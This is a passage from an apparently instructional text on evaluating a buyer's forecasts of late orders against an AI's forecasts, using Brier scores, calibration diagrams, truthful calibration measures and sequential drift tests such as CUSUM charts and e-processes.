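Scoring people by their percentage improvement over a reference, such as the AI, can do even more damage. Suppose the AI gives an order an 80% chance of being late and the buyer believes 60%. The AI's squared error will be 0.04 if the order is late and 0.64 if it isn't. Dividing the buyer's squared error by the AI's makes her error count 16 times as much when the order is late. If her manager averages the percentages over individual orders, she does best by reporting 96%. Given her belief, her expected improvement is 40% if she reports 96% and −162% if she honestly reports 60%.

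Gneiting and Raftery warn that percentage scores of this type are generally improper, even when the underlying rule is proper. They also note Murphy's finding that, for the Brier score, the problem diminishes when a single percentage is calculated over many independent forecasts. The western weather offices' seasonal percentages were therefore fairly safe from this problem, unlike a percentage for one order or one week.

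Subtracting the AI's Brier score from the buyer's is safer. Her report can't change the AI's score, so the subtraction doesn't change which report is best. In *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages "Hedging", and a Possible Remedy*, Colin argues that even this difference makes forecasters hedge towards the machine's forecast. If the machine forecasts a 50% chance of rain, a forecaster who says 0% gains 0.25 if it stays dry and loses 0.75 if it rains. But the larger loss is the Brier score's usual penalty for a confident mistake, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% still does best by saying 10%.

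Colin proposes squaring the difference between the forecaster's probability and the machine's, then counting it as a reward if the forecaster moved toward what actually happened and as an equal penalty if not. This would make matters worse, because anyone who thought rain more likely than not would expect the best score from saying 100%, as with absolute error.

People can also improve an average score by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 protects that average by skipping every event with a chance between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the chance exactly. At 30%, for example, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which would make her average worse. They suggest requiring an answer to every question, or filling gaps with the crowd's median forecast. In the buyer's log, the historical share of late deliveries would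 be a better way to fill gaps than the AI's forecast, which would give skipping an order the same score as copying the AI.

Averaging a score over time can cause a similar problem. Suppose a supplier has a 10% chance of going bankrupt within two weeks and is otherwise sure to survive the year. If it goes bankrupt, the question closes and the forecast from those two weeks makes up the whole score. If it survives, that forecast makes up only 2/52 of the score. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that a forecaster would do best by initially forecasting 74% instead of 10%. They found this flaw in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform. Basing each day's weight on the question's planned length, even if the question closes early, fixes the problem.

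### When copying the AI gives the best score

Copying the AI is a harder problem, because a proper scoring rule rewards it even when the rule is applied correctly. When the AI's probability is better than the buyer's own, copying it improves her expected score. Copying is also honest if she thinks the AI's forecast is the best number available, because that number is then what she believes.

Human forecasters faced an earlier version of this problem. Lawsen and Sempere examined Metaculus's 2021 points system, which rewarded people for forecasting many questions. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by entering the crowd's median every time without thinking.

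The buyer might hope to do better by moving only part of the way to the AI's forecast. The formula for the weather forecasters' scores also gives the best share of the distance to move:

best share = ½ + (first − AI) / (2D)

Here "first" and "AI" are the two Brier scores, and D is the average squared gap between the forecasts. The share can't usefully exceed 1. If the typical gap is 10 percentage points, D is 0.01. If the AI then scores 0.16 and the buyer's first forecasts score 0.165, she should move three quarters of the way toward the AI's forecast. If her first forecasts score 0.17 or worse, no fixed share does better than copying the AI, though she might still gain by overruling it only on orders she knows unusually well.

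A small shortfall in accuracy can thus be enough to make copying the best simple strategy. It happens when the buyer's disagreements with the AI don't, on average, point towards what happened. She can check this by averaging the following product over her orders:

(first forecast − AI forecast) × (outcome − AI forecast)

A positive average suggests that she knows something the AI's forecasts leave out. For order 4471, her forecast was 60%, the AI's was 80% and the order was late, so the product is −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, which is negative because she disagreed in the wrong direction. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a more general measure of how much people's decisions could add to the information in an AI's predictions.

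This calculation needs first forecasts because final forecasts can't show how well someone forecasts without the AI. Suppose a calibrated AI gives half of the orders a 20% chance of being late and the other half an 80% chance, for a Brier score of 0.16. One employee enters 50% as the first forecast every time, then copies the AI. Another studies each order, makes first forecasts as good as the AI's, then copies the AI too. Both sets of final forecasts score 0.16, as would those of a program that copied the AI's number. The employees' first forecasts score 0.25 and 0.16, respectively.

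Subtracting the AI's score from each employee's final score wouldn't distinguish them either, because the difference would be zero for both. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for AI forecasters, measuring how much better they forecast than the human crowd whose odds they could have copied.

A second AI is not a good substitute for a first forecast either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of the 0.77 comes from the method, since the models' errors on each question are all measured against the same outcome, and the models date from 2024. Still, two AIs that agree may easily both be wrong.

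Paying people to think also becomes more expensive as AI improves. Checking the AI's answer can improve the result only when the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in one case in ten, checking can earn an employee an extra accuracy bonus in at most one case in ten. If it is wrong in one case in a hundred, the bonus must be ten times larger to justify the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof covers tasks with right and wrong answers, but the same reasoning applies to a bonus for good final forecasts.

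One response is to pay for independent work directly. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment with such a bonus. In one version, the bonus was larger for cases where the AI was more likely to be wrong than right. The natural equivalent in a forecast log is to give the first forecast its own Brier score. Rewarding the improvement from first forecast to final forecast would be a mistake, because the buyer could increase it by deliberately making a bad first forecast.

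Even with a separate score for first forecasts, the buyer may be tempted to improve it by secretly consulting a chatbot first if money depends on it. It is safer to use first-forecast scores as feedback for the person who made the forecasts and keep the scores out of decisions about pay and promotion.

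## How is calibration read from a log?

A buyer with a Brier score of 0.22 could be overconfident, underconfident, or well calibrated but unable to tell late orders from on-time ones. To find out, she can draw a reliability diagram, which plots how often events happened against the probabilities she gave them.

The figures below are invented and cover the buyer's first forecasts for 200 orders. To keep the arithmetic short, every forecast is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Two imaginary colleagues used each probability equally often for their own orders.

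| First forecast | Orders | Late: the buyer | Late: a cautious colleague | Late: an optimistic colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 (20%) | 1 (2.5%) | 8 (20%) |
| 30% | 50 | 18 (36%) | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) |
| 50% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 24 (60%) |
| 70% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| 90% | 30 | 24 (80%) | 29 (97%) | 29 (97%) |

Each row becomes a point on the diagram, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of late orders on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal.

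The buyer's points form a line flatter than the diagonal. Her forecasts are too close to 0% and 100%, so she is overconfident. The cautious colleague's line is steeper than the diagonal because he is underconfident, like the Canadian intelligence analysts. The optimistic colleague's points all lie above the diagonal because, at every probability, more of his orders arrive late than he expects. The Great Falls weather forecasters had the opposite bias in the winter of 1972–73, when they overestimated the chance of rain.

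Comparing the average forecast with the share of orders that were late would reveal the optimist's miscalibration but not the buyer's. The optimist's forecasts average 47%, but 56.5% of his orders were late. The buyer's forecasts also average 47%, and exactly 47% of her orders were late, because her errors at the low and high ends cancel out.

A simple count does show that she is overconfident. She gave a probability other than 50% to 160 orders. If those probabilities were calibrated, she should have been wrong about roughly 34 of the orders, but she was wrong about 48. She was 79% confident on average and right 70% of the time.

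### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy published a formula that separates the Brier score exactly into a penalty for miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here pₖ is one of the probabilities the buyer used, nₖ is how often she used it, oₖ is the share of those orders that were late, and ō is the share of all orders that were late. With her figures, the terms are

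- penalty: (40 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.06² + 40 × 0² + 40 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.1²) / 200 = 0.0064
- resolution: (40 × 0.27² + 50 × 0.11² + 40 × 0.03² + 40 × 0.13² + 30 × 0.33²) / 200 = 0.0375
- uncertainty: 0.47 × 0.53 = 0.2491

Her Brier score is therefore 0.0064 − 0.0375 + 0.2491 = 0.2180.

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the same terms are differences between three Brier scores. The buyer scored 0.2180. She would have scored 0.2116 if she had said 20% wherever she said 10%, 36% wherever she said 30%, and so on. Her penalty is the difference between these two scores. If she had said 47% every time, she would have scored 0.2491. Her resolution is the difference between that and 0.2116. A perfect correction in hindsight would improve her score by only 3%, so she has much more to gain from learning to tell her orders apart.

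Miscalibration can worsen a score by far more than this. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) analysed 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the European weather centre's set of 52 model runs. The forecasts scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always stating the season's frequency of rain, because their miscalibration penalty (0.066) exceeded their resolution (0.044). A statistically corrected version had lower resolution (0.030) but also a smaller penalty (0.018), and it scored 0.232. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can't add resolution.

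### Why small logs mislead

Suppose the buyer is perfectly calibrated and gives 20 orders a 70% chance of being late. She should expect 14 late orders, with a standard error of about two orders, or ten percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20)). She will see 12 or fewer late orders 23% of the time and 16 or more 24% of the time. Her plotted point will therefore lie at least ten percentage points from the diagonal in nearly half of such logs.

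Real overconfidence is also easy to miss. A calibrated buyer would see fewer than 10 of the 20 orders arrive late only about 2% of the time, so a count that low would be good evidence that she is overconfident. But if the true chance of lateness were 60%, she would get a count that low only about 13% of the time.

Luck also inflates Murphy's penalty, because squaring makes errors in either direction positive. For a calibrated forecaster, each group of forecasts adds p(1 − p)/N on average. If the buyer were calibrated, her five groups would add (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09) / 200 = 0.0043, about two thirds of her actual penalty. Luck inflates resolution by a similar amount, so a small log makes a forecaster look both worse calibrated and more discerning than she is.

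Machine learning researchers often use the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts at each probability. The buyer's is 7 percentage points, but a perfectly calibrated buyer with the same forecasts would average about 5 points from luck alone. That average would rise to about 7 if the 200 forecasts were spread evenly over ten probabilities, and fall below 2 with 2,000 orders and the original five probabilities.

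The buyer's forecasts use five probabilities, so they are already grouped. An AI may say 63% one day and 64% the next, so someone has to sort its forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 70%, and the choice of bins can change the curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for the corrected Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different curves. With ten bins, the curve had a sharp spike near 25%, where there were few forecasts.

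Wide bins can completely hide miscalibration. If the buyer put all her forecasts in one bin, she would compare an average forecast of 47% with a late rate of 47% and calculate a penalty of zero. With three bins, for forecasts below, at and above 50%, her penalty would be 0.0062 and her resolution 0.0312. Murphy's three terms would then add up to 0.2241 instead of her true score of 0.2180.

In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe trace the mismatch between the Brier score and the sum of its usual three terms to differences between forecasts in the same bin, and add two terms to correct it. In their example of Pacific sea temperature forecasts, the three-term sum overstated the score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

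### Consistency bars and isotonic curves

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed adding bars that show how far each point could stray by luck. To make them, a computer simulates new outcomes for the buyer's forecasts as if her probabilities were correct, so an order she gave 70% has a 70% chance of being late. It calculates the share of late orders in each group, repeats the simulation perhaps a thousand times, and draws each group's bar around the middle 90% of its results. The buyer's bars would be roughly as follows.

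| First forecast | 90% consistency bar | Observed share late |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% to 17.5% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% to 40% | 36% |
| 50% | 37.5% to 62.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 57.5% to 82.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 80% to 97% | 80% |

Only the first point lies outside its bar, and a perfectly calibrated buyer would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one of the five outside. But each bar applies to only one point, and four of her points lean the same way. She can test the points together by counting the orders that turned out the less likely way. That count was 14 higher than expected, with a standard error of 5, and luck would rarely produce a gap that large. She should choose a test like this before looking at the diagram, because almost any small log contains some pattern that looks meaningful.

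Consistency bars make it harder to mistake scatter for miscalibration, but someone still has to choose the bins. The basic method also assumes that outcomes are independent. If 30 orders depend on the same port, the bars will be much too narrow. Pinson et al. (2009) developed bars that allow for correlation between successive forecasts.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to avoid having to choose bins. It fits a curve of observed rates that never falls as the forecast rises. Suppose the buyer had used finer probabilities, and 7 of 10 orders given a 60% chance of being late were late, along with 5 of 10 at 65% and 14 of 20 at 70%. The late rate falls from 70% to 50% between the first two groups, so the method merges them, giving 12 late orders out of 20, or 60%. The third group's rate is higher, at 70%, so it stays separate. The method keeps merging until no group has a lower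 rate than the one before it.

Each merged group appears as a flat stretch on the diagram. For the uncorrected Niamey forecasts, one stretch ran from about 40% to 81%, and it rained on 48% of the days with forecasts in that range. The method always gives the same curve for the same log. Replacing the forecasts with the values on the curve gives a version of Murphy's split that always adds up to the average score.

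The user must still choose how wide to make the bands that show the effect of luck, and the bands again assume independent cases. The method also assumes that events become more frequent as the forecast rises. If the buyer's 90% forecasts came true less often than her 70% forecasts, she would see a flat stretch instead of a fall, as *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) explains, so she should also look at the raw counts. Luck still inflates the penalty, because the curve is fitted to chance variation in the outcomes.

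*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) introduces a method that needs no bins. It sorts the forecasts by size, multiplies each one's error (outcome minus forecast) by the error of the next, adds up the products and divides by the number of forecasts. If the forecaster is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. If her forecasts around 70% are all too high, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign and their products are positive on average. Unlike the usual estimates, this one doesn't systematically overstate miscalibration.

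Chatterjee and Barber's strictest test would miss the buyer's miscalibration because the log has too few forecasts. With the log's number and spread of forecasts, and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the test would detect miscalibration only if its estimate exceeded about 0.063, which corresponds to a typical gap of 25 percentage points between forecast and frequency. The usual large-sample approximation would lower that threshold to about 15 points, but the buyer's typical gap is only 8. The simple count did detect the problem because it tests only for overconfidence or underconfidence, rather than for any kind of miscalibration. This narrower test is the better choice for a log of a few hundred orders.

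### Why calibration should not be the target

A buyer who gives every order a 47% chance of being late is calibrated as long as 47% of orders are late. She needs to know her factory's late rate to do this, but a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about what she is forecasting. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as she likes in the long run, whatever the outcomes.

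*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) sketches a proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the weather to make the forecaster poorly calibrated. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any random element, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to a convenient number and be nearly calibrated in the long run. Because one side's loss is the other's gain, the minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do equally well without hearing Nature's strategy first. So some random way of forecasting must be nearly calibrated in the long run against every possible sequence of weather.

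The randomness is essential because an adversary who controlled the weather and could predict each forecast could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%, and then no forecaster could stay calibrated.

Foster and Vohra also describe a later theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that extends the problem beyond calibration. Someone who knows nothing can pass any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. The result means that good calibration alone is no evidence of knowledge, though buyers are unlikely to use strategies for passing without knowledge, and 200 orders are hardly the long run. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend judging expertise by the Brier score instead, because it reflects resolution as well as calibration.

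A more realistic danger is that a buyer with a calibration target enters false forecasts to improve her record. Suppose she gave 100 orders a 70% chance of being late and only 60 were. If she then enters 70% for 34 orders that she is certain will be late, her record at 70% becomes 94 out of 134, which is almost exactly 70%, and her calibration diagram improves. Under the Brier score, each of those 34 forecasts would add a penalty of 0.09, while an honest forecast of 100% would add none.

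A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they believe, as they can under a proper scoring rule. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) began the study of this property in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* and found that all the existing measures they examined were far from truthful.

Even without deliberate repair, people who make fewer distinctions tend to score better on ordinary measures, because luck adds some error to each group of forecasts. An honest, calibrated buyer who uses five probabilities can expect a penalty of 0.0043 from luck, compared with 0.0012 for someone who always says 47%. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the true chances are scattered between one third and two thirds and an honest forecaster states each one exactly. No two forecasts are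 the same, so each forms its own group, and the expected calibration error is at least 33 percentage points, while someone who always says 50% gets an error close to zero.

Hartline and colleagues fix this with a two-bin measure. They choose a cut-off between 0% and 100%, sum the errors (forecast minus outcome) on each side, and add the squares of the two sums. They then average the result over all possible cut-offs and divide by the square of the number of forecasts. With a cut-off just above 50%, the buyer's errors sum to −7 on the low side and 7 on the high side, which gives 49 + 49 = 98. Her average over all cut-offs, before the final division, is 49.2, compared with about 35.2 expected from luck alone.

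Luck would add the same 35.2 however she grouped the orders, because the variances of independent outcomes add up. She therefore gains nothing by merging her forecasts, and always stating the overall rate can at best do as well as giving her honest forecasts.

This guarantee holds only if outcomes are independent and all forecasts are made before anyone learns a result. But the buyer learns what happened to old orders while she is forecasting new ones. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that in this setting no measure can be perfectly truthful if it also reliably separates calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. After an unlucky run, some dishonest forecast will always make the record look better. They also construct measures under which the most a forecaster can gain by lying becomes extremely small as the log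 grows. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows a different failure, in which a measure designed around people's decisions rewards forecasters for pretending to be less certain than they are.

It is simpler for the buyer to score her forecasts with the Brier score and use the diagram only to find out what is wrong. If the diagram shows a problem, software can correct her numbers for her. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave the same forecast before will, in the long run, remove the penalty for miscalibration without losing resolution. Her next 70% would become 60%, but that 60% is based on only 40 orders, so its standard error is about eight points.

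The choice of proper score matters little for judging calibration, as long as the score has an upper limit. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that forecasts whose calibration penalty shrinks to zero under the Brier score also become calibrated under every other such score. The result doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit.

### The first, AI and final forecasts on one diagram

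To compare her three sets of forecasts, the buyer should plot each as its own curve, using the same 200 orders and the same groups for all three. If the AI's forecasts are more finely graded than hers, using a separate group for every value would make the AI look worse calibrated than it is. Here is the full invented log, with the AI's forecasts also limited to five values.

| Forecast | Late: first forecast | Late: AI forecast | Late: final forecast |
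|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 of 40 (20%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| 30% | 18 of 50 (36%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| 50% | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 70% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| 90% | 24 of 30 (80%) | 35 of 40 (88%) | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| **Penalty** | 0.0064 | 0.0017 | 0.0036 |
| **Resolution** | 0.0375 | 0.0768 | 0.0607 |
| **Brier score** | 0.2180 | 0.1740 | 0.1920 |

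The AI's curve is closest to the diagonal, and the curve for her final forecasts mostly lies between the AI's curve and the one for her first forecasts. The advice helped her, but she would have scored better by copying it. Nearly nine tenths of the AI's lead over her first forecasts comes from resolution, which is hard to see in the curves. She should print the number of orders beside each point, because resolution depends on how many forecasts lie far from the overall rate.

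Other logs would produce other combinations. A curve flatter than the diagonal means overconfidence, as before.

| First | AI | Final | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter | On the diagonal | On the diagonal | The AI is correcting her overconfidence, which would return if she had to work without it |
| On the diagonal | On the diagonal | Flatter | She treats the AI's agreement as extra evidence |
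| On the diagonal | Flatter | Flatter | She follows an overconfident AI |
| Flatter | On the diagonal | Flatter | She is overconfident and gives the AI too little weight |
| Flatter | Flatter | Flatter | She and the AI rely on the same misleading evidence, or the orders have become harder to predict |
| On the diagonal, with every point near the overall rate | On the diagonal | On the diagonal | She no longer distinguishes between orders and relies on the AI to do it |

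These explanations are tentative. A flat first curve beside a well-calibrated AI could mean that she was always overconfident, that she enters her first forecasts carelessly, or that she has picked up the AI's confidence without its accuracy, as people did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Forecasts from before she had the AI would help her tell these apart.

The three curves share the same outcomes, so a strike that delays many orders will usually push all of them upward. Differences between the curves are therefore often better evidence than any one curve's distance from the diagonal.

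A separate diagram for orders on which she and the AI disagreed strongly can mislead. Even if both are well calibrated overall, the actual frequency in those cases will often fall between their forecasts, so both will look overconfident.

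## How can slow drift be told from chance?

Suppose the factory buyer gives many orders an 80% chance of arriving late, and for a long time 80% of them do. Then her judgment slips, and only 72% of the orders she rates at 80% arrive late. In a month with 20 such forecasts, she would see about 14 late orders instead of 16, and luck alone often moves the count by two.

The standard way to work out how many forecasts she needs assumes a single test at the end. A one-sided 5% test raises an alarm if so few orders were late that a calibrated forecaster would see so few only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of catching the slip, the number of forecasts is

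n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.72 × 0.28)) / (0.80 − 0.72)]² ≈ 168

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single outcome before and after the slip. The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Halving the size of the slip roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it.

| True frequency when she says 80% | Forecasts needed | Time at five forecasts a week |
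|---|---|---|
| 72% | about 170 | 8 months |
| 75% | about 420 | 19 months |
| 77% | about 1,140 | over 4 years |

These times assume that all five weekly forecasts are 80%. If only one of them is, collecting 170 takes more than three years. She can shorten the wait by testing forecasts of every size together, as in the earlier count of orders that turned out the less likely way. (Rare events take far longer.)

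The calculation also makes drift look easier to detect than it is, because it assumes that the whole slip happened on the first day. If the frequency falls steadily from 80% to 72% over a year of 260 forecasts, the same test at the end of that year detects the drift only about half the time. The calculation also assumes that she was calibrated to begin with. Without that assumption, she must compare two periods to show that she has changed. Luck affects both periods, so she needs about 350 forecasts in each.

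### Why monthly tests raise false alarms

Testing the log every month instead of waiting eight months raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the buyer is perfectly calibrated and tests all her forecasts so far at the end of each month. Her chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% in the first year and more than a quarter over five years. If she tests each month's forecasts separately, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% in the first year. With either method, the chance approaches 100% as she keeps testing.

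Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters and compared them with a standard 5% test, which should wrongly declare one of them better in 5% of runs. When they also ran the test after 150, 300 and 450 of the 600 forecasts, it did so in 12% of runs.

Checking continuously for drift makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes tests on language models that grade other models' answers. An ordinary test applied to a moving window of recent results raised false alarms in 75% of drift-free runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

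### Control charts

Factories solved a version of this problem long ago with control charts, which track a process continuously and signal when it seems to have changed. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart suits small, lasting changes.

To build one, the buyer first chooses the slip she wants to catch, here from 80% to 72%. A late order is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9 times as likely if she has slipped as if she hasn't, and an on-time order is 0.28 / 0.20 = 1.4 times as likely. She starts at 1 and multiplies by 0.9 after each late order and by 1.4 after each on-time one. Whenever the total falls below 1, she puts it back to 1. (The usual chart adds logarithms and resets to zero, which comes to the same thing.)

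If she sets the alarm threshold at 20, the chart detects the slip after about 120 forecasts on average, or 24 weeks. But while she is calibrated, it gives a false alarm about once every 1,170 forecasts, or every four and a half years. That may be tolerable for one buyer, but a company with 50 buyers would investigate about 11 false alarms a year. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower.

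*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts the chart to forecasts of any size and applies it to image classification. The user must still specify in advance which miscalibration to detect, and a poor choice can delay detection. In *Who Drifted*, a related chart with a properly set threshold controlled false alarms but missed a subtle real drift.

### Clinical prediction models

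The closest established practice is in medicine, where models predict risks such as a patient's chance of dying after an operation. Some surgical units plot a risk-adjusted CUSUM (cumulative sum), a running total that compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk. The death of a low-risk patient raises the total much more than the death of someone who was already likely to die.

That chart monitors the surgeons on the assumption that the model is correct. The same arithmetic can monitor the model if the quality of surgery is stable, but often it isn't. EuroSCORE, a widely used model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, was built on data from patients treated in 1995. As surgery improved, the unchanged model increasingly overestimated deaths, and its developers eventually replaced it.

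Hospitals have an advantage over the buyer because a large one may collect hundreds of outcomes a month, many of them known within 30 days. They may also look for bigger changes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* notes that earlier researchers treated a doubling or halving of the odds as meaningful. Halving the odds of an 80% forecast, from 4:1 to 2:1, lowers it to 67%, and a single test needs only about 63 forecasts to detect that. But hospitals share the buyer's difficulty with rescued cases. If a high predicted risk leads doctors to give treatment that saves the patient, the model will seem to have overestimated the risk.

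### An alarm that allows constant checking

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone checks it. The buyer uses the same factors as in the CUSUM chart but never resets the total to 1. She multiplies the total by 0.9 when an order is late and by 1.4 when it isn't, and raises the alarm if the total ever reaches 20.

The table shows the product when the orders arrive late at exactly the stated rate and when they arrive late at the lower one.

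| Forecasts at 80% | Product if 80% are late | Product if 72% are late |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 6.3 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 15.7 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 39.3 |

To see why this limits false alarms, imagine a gambler who bets £1 that the buyer has slipped. After each order, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.9 or 1.4. If the buyer is calibrated, the average factor is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.72 + 0.28 = 1

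so the game is fair. The gambler can't make it profitable by choosing when to stop, so someone who plans to stop at £20 still expects to have no more than £1 on average. The money can't go below zero either. If the gambler reached £20 in more than one game in 20, the average would be above £1, which is impossible. A calibrated buyer therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm, even if she checks after every order for the rest of her career.

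The CUSUM chart lacks this guarantee because resetting the total to 1 is like refunding the gambler's losses.

If the true rate is 72%, each forecast adds on average

0.72 × ln 0.9 + 0.28 × ln 1.4 = 0.01835

to the logarithm of the product. Reaching ln 20, which is about 3.00, therefore takes about 160 forecasts on average. The exact figure is nearer 170, because the product usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

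The e-process needs roughly 245 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the slip, even though its average wait seems to match the single test. After 168 forecasts, it will have detected the slip a little under two thirds of the time. The wait for 80% is longer, but the buyer can check whenever she likes and will often get an early alarm.

The method also works for other probabilities. If she says *p* and the suspected true chance is *q*, the factor is *q*/*p* when the event happens and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) when it doesn't. For a 30% forecast with a suspected chance of 36%, the factors are 1.2 and 0.914, which again average 1 if she is calibrated. Henzi and Ziegel show that these factors make the product grow fastest when the suspicion is right.

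A wrong suspicion can delay detection. If the buyer has slipped to 75%, the factors chosen for 72% need almost 600 forecasts on average, compared with about 410 for factors chosen for 75%. If she has slipped only to 76%, the product of the factors chosen for 72% barely grows. She can reduce this risk by running several e-processes with different suspected rates and averaging them, since the average is also a valid e-process. Henzi and Ziegel did this with five alternatives in some of their simulations.

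If she stays calibrated for a year before drifting, the product will typically have fallen to about 0.01 when the drift begins. Climbing from there to 20 takes about 400 forecasts, instead of the 160 needed from 1. She could reset the product to 1 every January, but each year would then carry its own 5% risk of a false alarm, so the risk over five years could be as high as 23% rather than 5%.

### How the methods performed on real forecasts

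An e-process can reveal drift that a summary of the whole log hides. *Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2023) uses e-processes to monitor statistically corrected forecasts for 22 German weather stations over about five years. At Schwerin, the day-ahead wind forecasts looked almost perfectly calibrated over the full period, and the e-process ended close to zero, but it had been above 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other afterwards, so the errors cancelled out.

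The Schwerin example also shows that an e-process can fall even when forecasts are poorly calibrated. Arnold and colleagues based each bet on the errors so far, so the e-process fell when the bias reversed. On the island of Helgoland, evidence against the temperature forecasts built up in the first half of each year but usually not in the second. A buyer whose suppliers struggle every winter could see the same pattern without any lasting change in her judgment.

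Their method is for forecasts of a whole range of outcomes. Suppose the buyer gives probabilities for every possible delivery date. An order that arrives on a date by which she gave it a 30% chance of arriving counts as 0.3. If she is calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no forecast has only two outcomes, so the method needs random numbers to spread the values out. With an 80% chance of lateness, an on-time order counts as a random number between 0 and 0.2, and a late one as a random number between 0.2 and 1. The random numbers add noise, so the simple factors above are a better choice for yes-or-no events.

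In *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023) use those factors but learn from the data which way the forecasts are wrong. Their test is an alternative to the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common check on clinical models that sorts forecasts into bins. They applied both tests to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, with 6,000 customers in the test set. For one set of corrected predictions, 80 reasonable choices of bins gave p-values from almost 0 to 0.91, so an analyst could have got either verdict by choosing the bins. The new test gave an e-value of about 20, which is the usual threshold. But it uses half the data to learn how the forecasts are wrong. Henzi and colleagues found it less powerful than the old test, especially with fewer than 2,000 cases, and the buyer would need almost eight years to log that many.

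Other methods compare two forecasters, such as the buyer and the AI. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, calculate a range for the average difference between the two forecasters' scores so far. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average difference at every point in time, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that probability only for one date fixed in advance. They tested the method on 25,165 major league baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Betting odds beat the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in Brier score. Establishing a difference that small can take thousands of forecasts.

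Henzi and Ziegel instead test whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every occasion. They compared two versions of a statistical method for day-ahead rain forecasts at Brussels airport, with Brier scores of 0.117 and 0.118. Their e-value was above 100, strong evidence that the slightly worse version wasn't always at least as good as the other. Choe and Ramdas analysed the same forecasts and found no clear difference on average. If a buyer beat the AI only on Sundays, Henzi and Ziegel's test could show that the AI wasn't always at least as good, even though the buyer did much worse overall.

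Neither comparison measures calibration alone, because a Brier score also reflects resolution. An average over the whole log is also slow to show a recent decline, because it includes years of good forecasts.

### Detecting change instead of miscalibration

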